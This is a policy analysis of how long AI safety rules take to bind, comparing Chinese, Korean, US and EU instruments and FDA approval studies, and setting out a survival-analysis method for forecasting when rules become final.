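China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services on April 11, 2023. It issued the final version, formally "interim measures", with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft. No legislature had to vote, and the regulator already ran a filing system for recommendation algorithms, which it extended to the new services.

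The measures are also the closest in the table to a working licensing regime. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. Baidu and several other companies cleared this process and opened their chatbots to the public on August 31, 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. These durations are a weak guide to how long a Western licensing office would take, because the Chinese regulator could settle the criteria privately with companies and faced little risk of a lawsuit.

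South Korea's AI Basic Act was slow to pass but took effect on schedule. Lawmakers introduced the first AI bills in 2020, and the National Assembly passed a merged version in December 2024. The act became law on January 21, 2025, and took effect on January 22, 2026. It left important details to a government decree, including the compute threshold for safety duties, which the government set at 10^26 operations. The decree was ready only weeks before the act took effect. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

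### US compute reporting

The United States was the first country to require companies to report large training runs, and it did so within three months. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

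The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) met the deadline by sending a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, day 88. It could move that fast because it already had the legal power and the paperwork, so it needed no new rule to ask the first questions. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS had long used it to survey industrial sectors, and the White House had already approved the general form of those surveys.

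But the order called for ongoing reports, so BIS proposed a rule to require them. It published the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), on September 11, 2024, 317 days after the order. The rule would require anyone planning within six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify BIS every quarter. The same duty would apply to clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if the links between their machines were fast enough.

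BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. By comparison, the cyber incident rule would cover over 316,000 organizations. The 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule might not have applied to any finished model at first.

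BIS gave the public 30 days to comment. The rule was still a proposal 101 days after comments closed, when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The fastest of the four new regulatory systems timed earlier took 16 months from proposal to final rule. At that pace, the compute rule would have become final in January 2026. To finish before the change of president, BIS would have had to propose the rule much sooner or use an interim final rule.

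The wording of a forecast question about this history matters more than the choice of base rate. The US government first compelled companies to report on large models 88 days after the order, but no standing compute-reporting rule took effect, so the answer depends on which of the two the question asked about.

### The older rule for cloud providers

A second US rule has been waiting much longer. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The concern was that hackers rent American servers, use them for attacks and move on before investigators can identify who was responsible. The order gave the department 180 days to propose rules.

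The department published an advance notice in September 2021, two months after that deadline, and received 21 comments. The proposal itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared on January 29, 2024, three years and ten days after the order. Biden's AI order seems to have prompted it. That order gave the department 90 days to propose a related duty, which would require cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS put both duties in one document and published it 91 days after the AI order.

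Comments on the proposed rule were due by April 29, 2024. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy used in AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Trump's revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting part but left in place his own 2021 order, which still supports the identity checks. As of December 2026, the rule counts as unfinished after at least five years and ten months. It also fits the pattern in Public Citizen's data, where rules that began with an advance notice took about twice as long.

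BIS issued the compute survey and the cloud proposal within three days of each other to meet the same 90-day deadline. The survey was binding on companies immediately, but the cloud proposal is still not binding. Because BIS handled both under the same president, much of the difference must be because the survey was a letter sent under an existing power and the cloud proposal needed a new rule.

### The European duty to notify

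The EU has a narrower version of the reporting duty that the United States lost. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, so a notice can be due before training ends.

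The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself. Unlike the American order, the rules do not require anyone to report a computing cluster.

| | US reporting under the 2023 order | EU notification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order using a 1950 statute | AI Act |
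| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Clusters covered | Yes | No |
| When to report | One survey, then quarterly under the proposed rule | Within two weeks |
| Basis to first duty | 88 days | About 14 months |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force and enforceable |

The American route was about a year faster, but a president was able to end it alone. Removing the European duty would take a vote of the Parliament and the member states' governments. That requirement gives the duty only limited protection, since the same legislators changed the dates for the high-risk rules in eight months.

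### The White House accord

The Trump administration's approach to AI safety relies on promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with four commitments and no deadlines. The deadlines came 65 days later, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

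If the companies keep to this, they will have hired auditors 93 days after signing, faster than any of the audit systems under Sarbanes-Oxley, CMMC or the European device law. But this comparison makes the accord look stronger than it is, because a company can hire any auditor it chooses, the auditor has no deadline to finish, and the government has no penalty for companies that miss a date. The accord should therefore not count in a forecast of when an audit requirement will bind AI developers. The pledges could still shorten the time needed to set up a later mandatory system by giving auditors early customers and some experience.

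### Durations by type of instrument

The next table groups the 13 cases by what still had to happen before the duty could start. It measures time from enactment for statutes, from the order for US executive actions, from the public draft for China's measures and from signature for the accord.

| Type | Cases | Time to first duty | Median | Postponed or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing statute | EU general-purpose models, California, New York, Illinois, Colorado | 3 to 32 months | 12 months | 2 of 5 |
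| Statute needing rules or standards | South Korea, EU high-risk uses, EU high-risk products | 12 to 50 months | 42 months | 2 of 3 |
| Executive action | US survey, US reporting rule, US cloud rule, China | 3 and 4 months, two never | None yet | 2 of 4 |
| Voluntary pledge | White House accord | 3 months | One case | 0 of 1 |

Self-executing statutes were the most dependable type, but two postponements doubled their median wait after enactment, which would otherwise have been under six months. Both postponements happened because legislators changed their minds, which a self-executing duty does not prevent. Counting from the first bill instead of enactment, the median for the five statutes is about two years.

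Statutes that needed rules or standards took more than three times as long, though the 42 months comes from a single law. The two EU entries moved together for the same reasons, so this row holds only two independent cases. South Korea took 12 months and Europe will take at least 42, so a forecaster can only give that wide range.

Executive action has no median time yet, because two of the four cases never produced a duty. Companies had to comply within three or four months when agencies could use existing powers and forms, but the US government has not finished a new rule where it needed one. The two successes average about 3.5 months, but that figure leaves out the two failures.

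Governments postponed or revoked 6 of the 13 entries. Several entries share one law or order, so it is fairer to count the ten separate decisions. Governments changed the timetable or withdrew the instrument in four of these: the EU AI Act, the New York and Colorado laws, and the 2023 executive order. Including the cloud rule, which is unfinished, would make five.

These numbers are fragile. The range from the shortest to the longest of five independent cases has about a 94 percent chance of containing the true median of the wider class (1 − 2 × (1/2)^5). For self-executing statutes, that range is 3 to 32 months. Leaving out any one of the five gives a median between 9 and 13 months. The cases are not fully independent, though, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. Three of the five have also not started to apply. Their January 2027 start dates are close enough to be fairly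 safe, but they could still change.

The sample also leaves out bills that failed, such as California's SB 1047. Canada's government introduced an AI and data act in June 2022, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In South Korea, bills from the previous assembly expired before the successful version appeared. The medians therefore apply only once a law is signed or an order is issued. Anyone forecasting from a bill, such as the FRONTIER Act or other pending US proposals, first has to estimate whether it will pass.

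## Why first cases are delayed or hurried

A forecaster who knows only how long past cases took can't tell whether a new AI rule will be faster or slower, because that depends on what caused the delays and whether those causes will recur. Some causes exist because a case is new, and fade as the regulator decides more cases like it. Others affect any contested decision, even when the product is familiar.

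### No agreed test

A regulator can't judge an application until it knows what evidence would be enough. If nobody has settled this in advance, the applicant guesses, the reviewers ask for something different, and the two sides work it out during the review. In Stern's study of medical devices, written FDA guidance was associated with reviews about six months shorter.

Early agreement also saves time before the application. Drugs in the FDA's breakthrough program, whose makers get intensive advice from senior staff, spent 23 percent less time in late-stage development, according to research that ITIF describes. Between the final trials and filing, less experienced companies saved more time than experienced ones, probably because they knew less about what the agency wanted.

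AI licensing would have this problem because, outside China, no government has settled what evidence a developer would need to win approval for a model. Late technical standards were a main reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Compute reporting mostly avoids the problem, because a company can count training operations without anyone agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

### The regulator's reason to wait

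Even with a good test, a regulator may gain by waiting for more results. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats product approval as an optimal stopping problem, a choice of when to stop gathering evidence and act. The regulator in the model wants to protect its reputation for safety. If it approves a product that later hurts people, the harm is public, and withdrawing the product does not repair its reputation. Delay hurts the regulator only when companies or customers press for a decision.

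A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a regulator gains 10 points by approving a safe product and loses 30 by approving a dangerous one. It can decide today, or lose 1 point of political support by waiting for a test that will settle whether the product is safe. If the product has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, approving it today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points on average, because the regulator would then approve the product only if it is safe.

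| Case | Chance of danger | Cost of waiting | Value of approving today | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 20% | 1 | 2 | 7 | Wait |
| Familiar product | 2% | 1 | 9.2 | 8.8 | Approve |
| New product, strong public pressure | 20% | 7 | 2 | 1 | Approve |
| New product, slow test | 20% | 5 | 2 | 3 | Wait, for longer |

If it could not wait, this regulator would approve any product with less than a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. When waiting is possible and loses it 1 point, it approves immediately only if that chance is below about 3 percent. It delays products between those two figures, even though they look worth approving.

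In Carpenter's full model, evidence arrives gradually, and the regulator approves as soon as its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, η(t) = δA − S(t)²F″/2σ². A is the political payoff from approval, δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future, S(t) is its remaining uncertainty, and σ is the noise in the evidence. F″ reflects how much the regulator gains from the ability to respond to new evidence. Uncertainty is greatest at the start, so the threshold is strictest then and loosens toward δA as evidence accumulates.

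Very quick approvals are rare in the model, and some products never win approval even though the regulator has no power to refuse them. Frequent applicants get faster decisions because the regulator knows them better. A familiar company can get a faster decision than an unknown rival even if its safety record is somewhat worse.

The model may also explain why being first goes with faster approval for drugs but slower approval for devices. Patients press hardest for the first treatment for a disease, which raises A, while a new kind of device brings more uncertainty, which raises S. Because drug makers all run similar trials, the first drug for a disease may not be much harder to assess than the fifth, so pressure from patients matters more. This interpretation fits both results, but it is not a measured effect.

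How much reason a regulator has to wait before approving an AI model depends partly on how the developer releases it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that are already on the internet, so a regulator should be slower to approve publishing the weights. It would still have some reason to wait when the model can be switched off, because it would be blamed for a disaster even if the company then shut the model down.

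The other half of the calculation is the harm from delay, which depends on whether the statute lets companies keep selling models while they wait. If it doesn't, large and well-connected companies would press the agency to decide every case quickly. Under a reporting duty, companies wouldn't have to wait, because the agency has nothing to approve.

### Too few people who know the product

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) covers 843 applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry.

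Reviews can't keep getting 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people added. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). At that rate, the growth would have shortened reviews by about 45 months, but the average approval took only 24 months in 1991. The estimate is more useful for an understaffed office than for a large one.

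An AI licensing office would start out understaffed because it would compete with developers and auditors for the same small pool of experts. The shortage is worst for a new kind of product because no one has experience reviewing it yet, so a bigger budget would solve only part of the problem.

### Delays that any contested decision meets

Incomplete or weak applications delay approvals even in long-established systems. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt. Another 71 won approval after resubmission, a median of 435 days after the first refusal, and the longest delay was six and a half years. Of the 151 that failed at first, 24 had unresolved questions about the right dose, and 20 had trials that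 measured an unsuitable outcome.

Drug makers made these mistakes under rules that were decades old, so the first applicants for an AI license would probably make more. Developers also replace models so often that they might abandon a refused application and apply to license a newer model instead. A table of resubmission times would not include those cases.

Lawsuits can delay a rule or speed it up. Companies can ask a court to suspend a rule they dislike, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes an agency spend longer on its explanations. But advocates can sue over a missed deadline. After such a suit, the FDA eventually finished all the rules that a 2011 food-safety law required, according to a casebook on H2O, a free legal textbook platform. In the bitcoin fund case, a court ruling led to approval within five months, after a decade of refusals.

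Opponents of the first rule under a new AI statute could dispute the meaning of terms such as "frontier model", because no earlier decisions would have settled it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, US judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress could reduce the risk of such disputes by defining the terms itself.

A change of administration matters much more for a rule than for a single approval. In a separate 2002 study, Carpenter found that drug approval times did not change with the party or ideology of presidents and congressional majorities. The faster reactor reviews of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a determined president can change the pace of approvals, but those applications still went ahead. The US compute-reporting rule was still a proposal when a new president revoked the order behind it, and it went no further.

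Agencies anticipate such changes. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter argues that they "slow-roll" rules when the political climate is unfavorable and "fast-track" them when it is favorable. Rules that take longer to write are also more likely to span an inauguration. If work starts at a random point in a presidential term, a rule that takes two years has a 50 percent chance of spanning one, and a rule that takes four years is certain to. A federal AI rule that creates a new system will usually span at least one inauguration, though the incumbent may win.

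Conflict between state and federal law adds a risk of delay that drug, aircraft and reactor approvals mostly lack, because one federal agency makes the safety decision in each field. Such conflict contributed to the long delay in enforcing REAL ID, since Congress needed the states to issue the cards and many passed laws against taking part.

States have regulated AI before Congress, and the dispute is over whether Congress should override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A later federal law could still replace state duties that companies already meet, possibly with requirements that don't apply until an agency issues a rule. A forecast for a particular state's law should include some chance that federal law will replace it.

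### Conditions that speed decisions up

Organized demand puts pressure on regulators to decide quickly. Carpenter's 2002 study found that the FDA reviewed a drug faster if the disease got more media coverage or had a richer patient organization. AIDS activists protested in large numbers at the agency's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI, which it approved quickly. An AI licensing office would face less of this pressure as long as the public could keep using existing models. Developers would be the most organized group petitioning it.

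Emergencies have the same effect, but more strongly. The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within three weeks of each application because every week of delay visibly led to more deaths. An AI emergency would more likely speed up restrictions than approvals. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, helped the FDA win wider powers in 1962, partly because the agency had declined to approve the drug. Even a law passed after a disaster still has to go through the later stages, as the wait for the first Sarbanes-Oxley internal-control audits showed.

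Having an earlier case or law to copy also saves time. Follow-on reviews of devices and reactors took roughly 30 to 60 percent less time than the originals, and New York and Illinois could borrow from California's frontier AI law. These state laws are useful models for rules on reporting and published safety plans, but they help little with licensing. Approval is also faster when a rule covers few firms, because a small office can deal with them all and fewer people object. The US compute-reporting proposal would have covered at most 15 companies.

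Fees tied to deadlines have the best-measured effect. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found that average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year, which would have brought them to 20.4 months without the user-fee laws. That leaves about six of the ten months attributable to the laws, and much of that gain came in the first five years.

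The law gave the FDA money and deadlines together, so the estimate does not show which mattered more. By about 2000, fees were paying for nearly half of the agency's drug reviews, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* The link between staffing and speed suggests that much of the gain in speed came from the money. Critics objected from the start that the law made the agency too dependent on the companies it regulates, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. AI developers could easily afford such fees. An office with 100 reviewers costing $300,000 each would need $30 million a year, or $2.5 million from each of a dozen companies. Having so few payers strengthens the critics' objection, because losing one would cut the office's income by a twelfth.

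### What happens just before a deadline

Deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues analyzed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a still-pending drug, compared with a common baseline. Approvals bunched in the months when deadlines fell only after the deadlines were introduced. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it.

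| Month of review | Approval rate under the 12-month deadline | Approval rate under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The drop after the peak was statistically clear for the 12-month deadline but not for the 10-month one. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate fell from 17.5 in month six to 1.5 in month eight.

Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Among 337 drugs from 1993 onward, their odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 3.3 times those of other drugs. Their odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but that figure is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers cut short the final work on labels and risk plans. A missed deadline is obvious at once, unlike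 a poor decision, which may take years to show.

The dispute began with an earlier version of the study, from 2008. FDA officials said they could not reproduce its numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the agency's own records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but reclassifying a few drugs could change it a good deal.

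The FDA also objected to the comparison group. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an agency official said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Yet only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected figures count as near-deadline approvals. The 2012 study measured deadlines from the first submission, which may explain part of the difference. A drug that the FDA refused and later approved would fall into the "other" group, even if the second decision came just before a deadline. Such drugs had extra study, so the comparison may partly reflect the value of a second review.

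Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*, after correcting what they considered clear data errors and adding other factors that could affect safety. They found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, just as Carpenter had a stake in defending his own work.

Evidence from other countries supports a link between rushing and harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, even without a formal deadline. Patients taking those drugs had more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The FDA's breakthrough program seems to have avoided this harm, perhaps because it saves time by improving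 trials early, while a deadline rushes the end of the review.

The bunching of decisions before review deadlines is well established, but how much it harms safety is still in doubt. If an AI licensing office had fees and a fixed review clock, its decisions would probably cluster in the last weeks before each deadline. Deadlines for writing rules do not have this effect, because agencies usually lose little by missing them.

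Hurried reviews could compromise safety more for AI than for drugs. In *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2007) showed with a mathematical model that regulators can make more errors when some of the evidence comes from rare, stark events. The most serious AI risks involve such events, so a short review might find nothing wrong with a dangerous model. For drugs, Carpenter proposed steady growth in the agency's resources and more flexible deadlines, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*.

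### Which causes carry over to AI

In most fields, delays caused by novelty shrink after the first few cases. They may last longer in AI, because a test designed for one generation of models may not suit the next. The first three rows of the table list causes that arise from novelty, and the next four list causes that can delay any contested decision.

| Cause | Usual size where measured | Direction for AI |
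|---|---|---|
| No agreed test | About 6 months of a device review | Much slower for licenses and audits, little effect on reporting |
| Regulator gains by waiting | Not measured separately | Slower for licenses, especially for models with public weights |
| Too few qualified staff | 3.3 months per 100 drug reviewers | Slower at first |
| Incomplete applications | Median of 435 days for drugs approved later | Slower, or abandoned applications |
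| Litigation | Not measured | Either way, more likely slower for a first rule |
| Change of administration | No effect found on drug reviews, but can end a rule | Slower or never for US federal rules |
| State and federal conflict | Not measured | Uncertain, could remove state duties |
| Fees tied to deadlines | About 6 months off drug approvals | Faster, if a law creates them |
| Emergency | Vaccine reviews of 3 weeks instead of 8 months or more | Faster for new laws, less so for the rules under them |
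| Organized demand | Up to several months for drugs | Weak while existing models stay on sale |
| Earlier case or law to copy | Follow-on reviews 30 to 60 percent shorter | Faster for reporting and safety plans, not yet for licensing |
| Few regulated firms | Not measured | Faster for rules limited to frontier developers |

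## Turning past cases into a probability distribution

A forecaster can turn past durations into a curve showing the chance that a rule will be final by any given date. The worked example is the time a US agency takes to issue a final rule after a statute orders one.

### Step 1: choose and weight the reference classes

A reference class has to be large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new case for a fair comparison (*From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, 2013), but these aims conflict.

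A narrow reference class lets forecasters use what they know about the case. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than the average rule, and that rules needing both an advance notice and a full small-business analysis took 4.7 years on average. A forecaster who used the average for all rules would expect such a rule far too soon.

But narrow classes contain few cases. For compute reporting, the obvious class is new federal duties to send data to a regulator. Rules on reporting swaps (contracts in which two parties exchange payments) took about 17 months, going by the date in The OTC Space's *Dodd Frank Progress Report from Davis Polk* (2012). The cyber incident rule has taken at least 56 months, and a president ended the compute-reporting rule before it was final. Three cases with such different outcomes are of little help in predicting a fourth.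 *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes the same conflict in company forecasts, and a follow-up, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), warns that a very small class can bias a forecast as much as one that is too broad.

A forecaster should use more than one class of past cases and weight them. One class is nine rules that set up a new regulatory system, and another is the nearly 400 rules that the Dodd-Frank Act required. Within two years of the law, agencies had finished 22 percent of the nine and 31 percent of the Dodd-Frank rules. A forecaster who trusts the nine somewhat more might weight them 60 to 40, which gives a 26 percent chance of a final rule within two years. The forecaster should repeat this calculation for each date, because averaging the two medians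 loses the spread of completion times.

A common error is to fill the reference class with notorious cases. The Cato Institute made this complaint about the ossification debate, in which critics argued from a few famous delays. One sign of the error is that every case on the list comes with a story about why it was late. A complete list from one statute includes both slow and fast cases. Under Dodd-Frank, agencies finished a rule making firms that bundle loans into securities keep some of the risk more than four years after the law passed, according to Davis Polk's *Q4 2014 Dodd Frank Progress Report*. But hedge funds were registering with the SEC under the same law within a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*.

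### Step 2: count the unfinished cases

The cyber incident rule and the national licensing standards for drug wholesalers are the two unfinished rules among the nine. Congress wanted the licensing standards by November 2015, but the FDA did not propose them until February 2022 (Arnold & Porter, 2022) and still described them as a proposal in June 2026.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses such cases for as long as anyone has observed them. It estimates S(t), the probability that a case is still unfinished after time t:

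S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a case finished

Here d is the number of cases that finished at that time, and n is the number still unfinished and under observation just before it. *Survival Analysis Part I* gives the derivation. S falls when a case finishes. A case still unfinished when its data end leaves S unchanged but drops out of n for all later times.

| Rule | Months from statute | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
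|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley internal controls (companies) | 10 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| Stablecoin issuers (OCC) | 15 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.78 |
| Space launch licenses | 41 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.67 |
| Crowdfunding | 42 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.56 |
| Small drones | 52 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.44 |
| Cyber incident reporting | 56, unfinished | | | 0.44 |
| Pentagon contractor audits | 69 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| Reactor licensing, Part 53 | 86 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
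| Drug wholesaler licenses | 150, unfinished | | | 0.15 |

The median is the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less, which is 52 months. Dropping the two unfinished rules would shorten it to 42 months. With only nine cases, the curve is rough, and the standard error on its value of 0.44 at month 52 is about 17 percentage points.

The Dodd-Frank list shows a larger effect. Agencies had finished 123 of 398 rules after two years, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012). The firm's later reports counted 158 finished rules in 2013 (*Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report*), 208 in 2014 (*Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report*) and 274 of 390 in 2016 (*Dodd-Frank Progress Report*). Interpolating between these counts gives a median completion time of about 3.8 years for all the rules, but about 2.4 years for the 274 finished by 2016.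 A researcher in 2016 who timed only finished rules would have underestimated the median by more than a year.

Counting only approved applications introduces survivor bias, because it leaves out those still waiting or never approved. For drugs, GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) was the first study to cover all applications, including those the FDA had not approved. Drugs submitted in 1987 and later approved had waited 33 months on average, but the FDA took 58 months to approve half of everything submitted that year. The first figure is a mean and the second a median. For skewed durations, the mean is usually larger than the median, so the gap would probably be wider if both figures were medians.

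Leaving cases out can be reasonable when the question is only how fast reviewers work. Xconomy's *Drug Review Times Not Shortened Much by Single Expedited Review Designation* describes a later GAO analysis that covered 637 drug applications, excluded withdrawn and unfinished ones, and timed only the first review cycle.

Survivor bias makes approvals look faster in recent years than in earlier ones, because only the quick cases from recent years have had time to finish.

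### Step 3: set a separate probability of "never"

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that a case which drops out of the count had the same prospects as those that stayed in. That is reasonable for the cyber incident rule, which agencies are still working on, but wrong for a rule that a president has revoked. If the revoked compute-reporting rule is added to the nine cases as an ordinary unfinished case, S(t) after month 86 is 0.15. If it is kept in n permanently, as a case that will never finish, S(t) is 0.25.

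Medical statisticians handle this with a mixture cure model, which *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* sets out for cancer patients. In its simplest form,

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

where π is the share of cases that will never finish and S_u(t) is the curve for the rest. If π is 0.2, the chance that a rule ever appears is 80 percent, however long the forecaster waits.

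Where to get π depends on how far the case has come and how firmly the law requires it.

| Starting point | Share without a result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Statute permits or requires a rule | About 60% over 40 years | Yackee and Yackee |
| Dodd-Frank required the rule | 21% not even proposed after 6 years | Davis Polk |
| Interior Department proposed the rule | About 12% | Yackee and Yackee |
| Company applied for a new drug, 1987–1992 | 44% not approved by May 1995 | GAO |

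GAO found that the FDA had approved 63 percent of drug applications from the most experienced companies and 41 percent from the least experienced. Applicants to a new licensing office would all be inexperienced with it, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

Reading π off the place where the curve goes flat is the kind of reasoning that *No cure for cure models* calls "wishful thinking", because few cases remain at that end of the curve. The number of Dodd-Frank rules not yet proposed fell from 96 after four years to 83 in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2015) and 80 in 2016, so it looked as if about a fifth of the rules would never be proposed. But the drug wholesaler standards also had no proposal after six years, and the FDA proposed them after eight.

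If the forecast chance of a final rule approaches 100 percent at distant dates, the forecaster has left out the possibility that the rule is never finalized. The exact value of π matters less for a question with a deadline, such as whether a rule will be final by 2030, because "never" and "after 2030" both make the answer no.

### Step 4: fit a skewed curve

With few cases, the Kaplan-Meier curve moves in large steps and gives no sensible answer between them. A smooth curve fills the gaps. The lognormal is a common choice for durations because it cannot fall below zero and has a long right tail. It assumes that the logarithm of the duration follows the normal bell curve, and it has two parameters, the median m and the spread σ. The chance of finishing by time t is

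F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal probability, available in any spreadsheet.

Some evidence supports this choice. Carpenter, in *Commands and Estimates*, fitted several curves to the same 843 drug applications, treating the 320 unapproved ones as unfinished cases. The lognormal fitted better than two common alternatives, the Weibull and the Gompertz, with log-likelihoods of −833, −841 and −901 respectively (closer to zero is better). The predicted median was 22 months under the lognormal and 26 under the Weibull. The lognormal's σ was 0.73, after allowing for differences between companies and diseases.

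For the Dodd-Frank rules, the median m is 3.8 years. Parker Poe (2011) reported that agencies had finished 38 rules by July 1, 2011, 345 days (0.945 years) after the law's enactment. That is 9.5 percent of about 400 rules. Since Φ(−1.31) = 0.095, σ = ln(3.8/0.945)/1.31 = 1.06. The next table compares this curve with the actual counts. Its last column uses a curve that assumes 20 percent of rules never appear and the rest have a median of 2.6 years and a σ of 0.84.

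| Time since the law | Rules final | Actual share | Lognormal | Lognormal with 20% "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 38 of about 400 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 17 months | 86 of 400 | 21.5% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 years | 123 of 398 | 31% | 27% | 30% |
| 3 years | 158 of 398 | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| 4 years | 208 of 398 | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| 5 years 2 months | 249 of 390 | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| 6 years | 274 of 390 | 70% | 67% | 67% |

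Both curves stay within six points of the counts, but they diverge later. The plain lognormal predicts that 86 percent of the rules will be finished after 12 years, while the other curve predicts 77 percent. Six years of data are not enough to tell which is right.

Both curves give a 2 to 3 percent chance of a final rule within 180 days and about a 10 percent chance within one year. A statutory deadline may raise these figures a little. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that by the end of 2011 agencies had finished 86 rules, including 51 of the 200 whose deadlines had passed. That is 25.5 percent of the rules that were due and 17.5 percent of the other 200. Some of this gap may exist because Congress set early dates for the easier rules.

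A poorly chosen curve is easy to spot because it produces absurd probabilities. A plain bell curve fitted to the seven finished rules in step 2 (mean 45 months, standard deviation 27) gives a 5 percent chance that the agency issues the rule before Congress passes the law. A spread that is too small is harder to notice. The slow rules on crowdfunding, drones, cyber incidents and reactors suggested a median of four years with an 80 percent range of two to eight. That implies a σ of 0.54 and about a 1 in 200 chance of finishing within a year. But agencies finished 38 Dodd-Frank rules within a year, and the Sarbanes-Oxley rule took ten months. The Dodd-Frank curve has a wider 80 percent range, about one to fifteen years, and is safer to use when the forecaster knows little about the rule.

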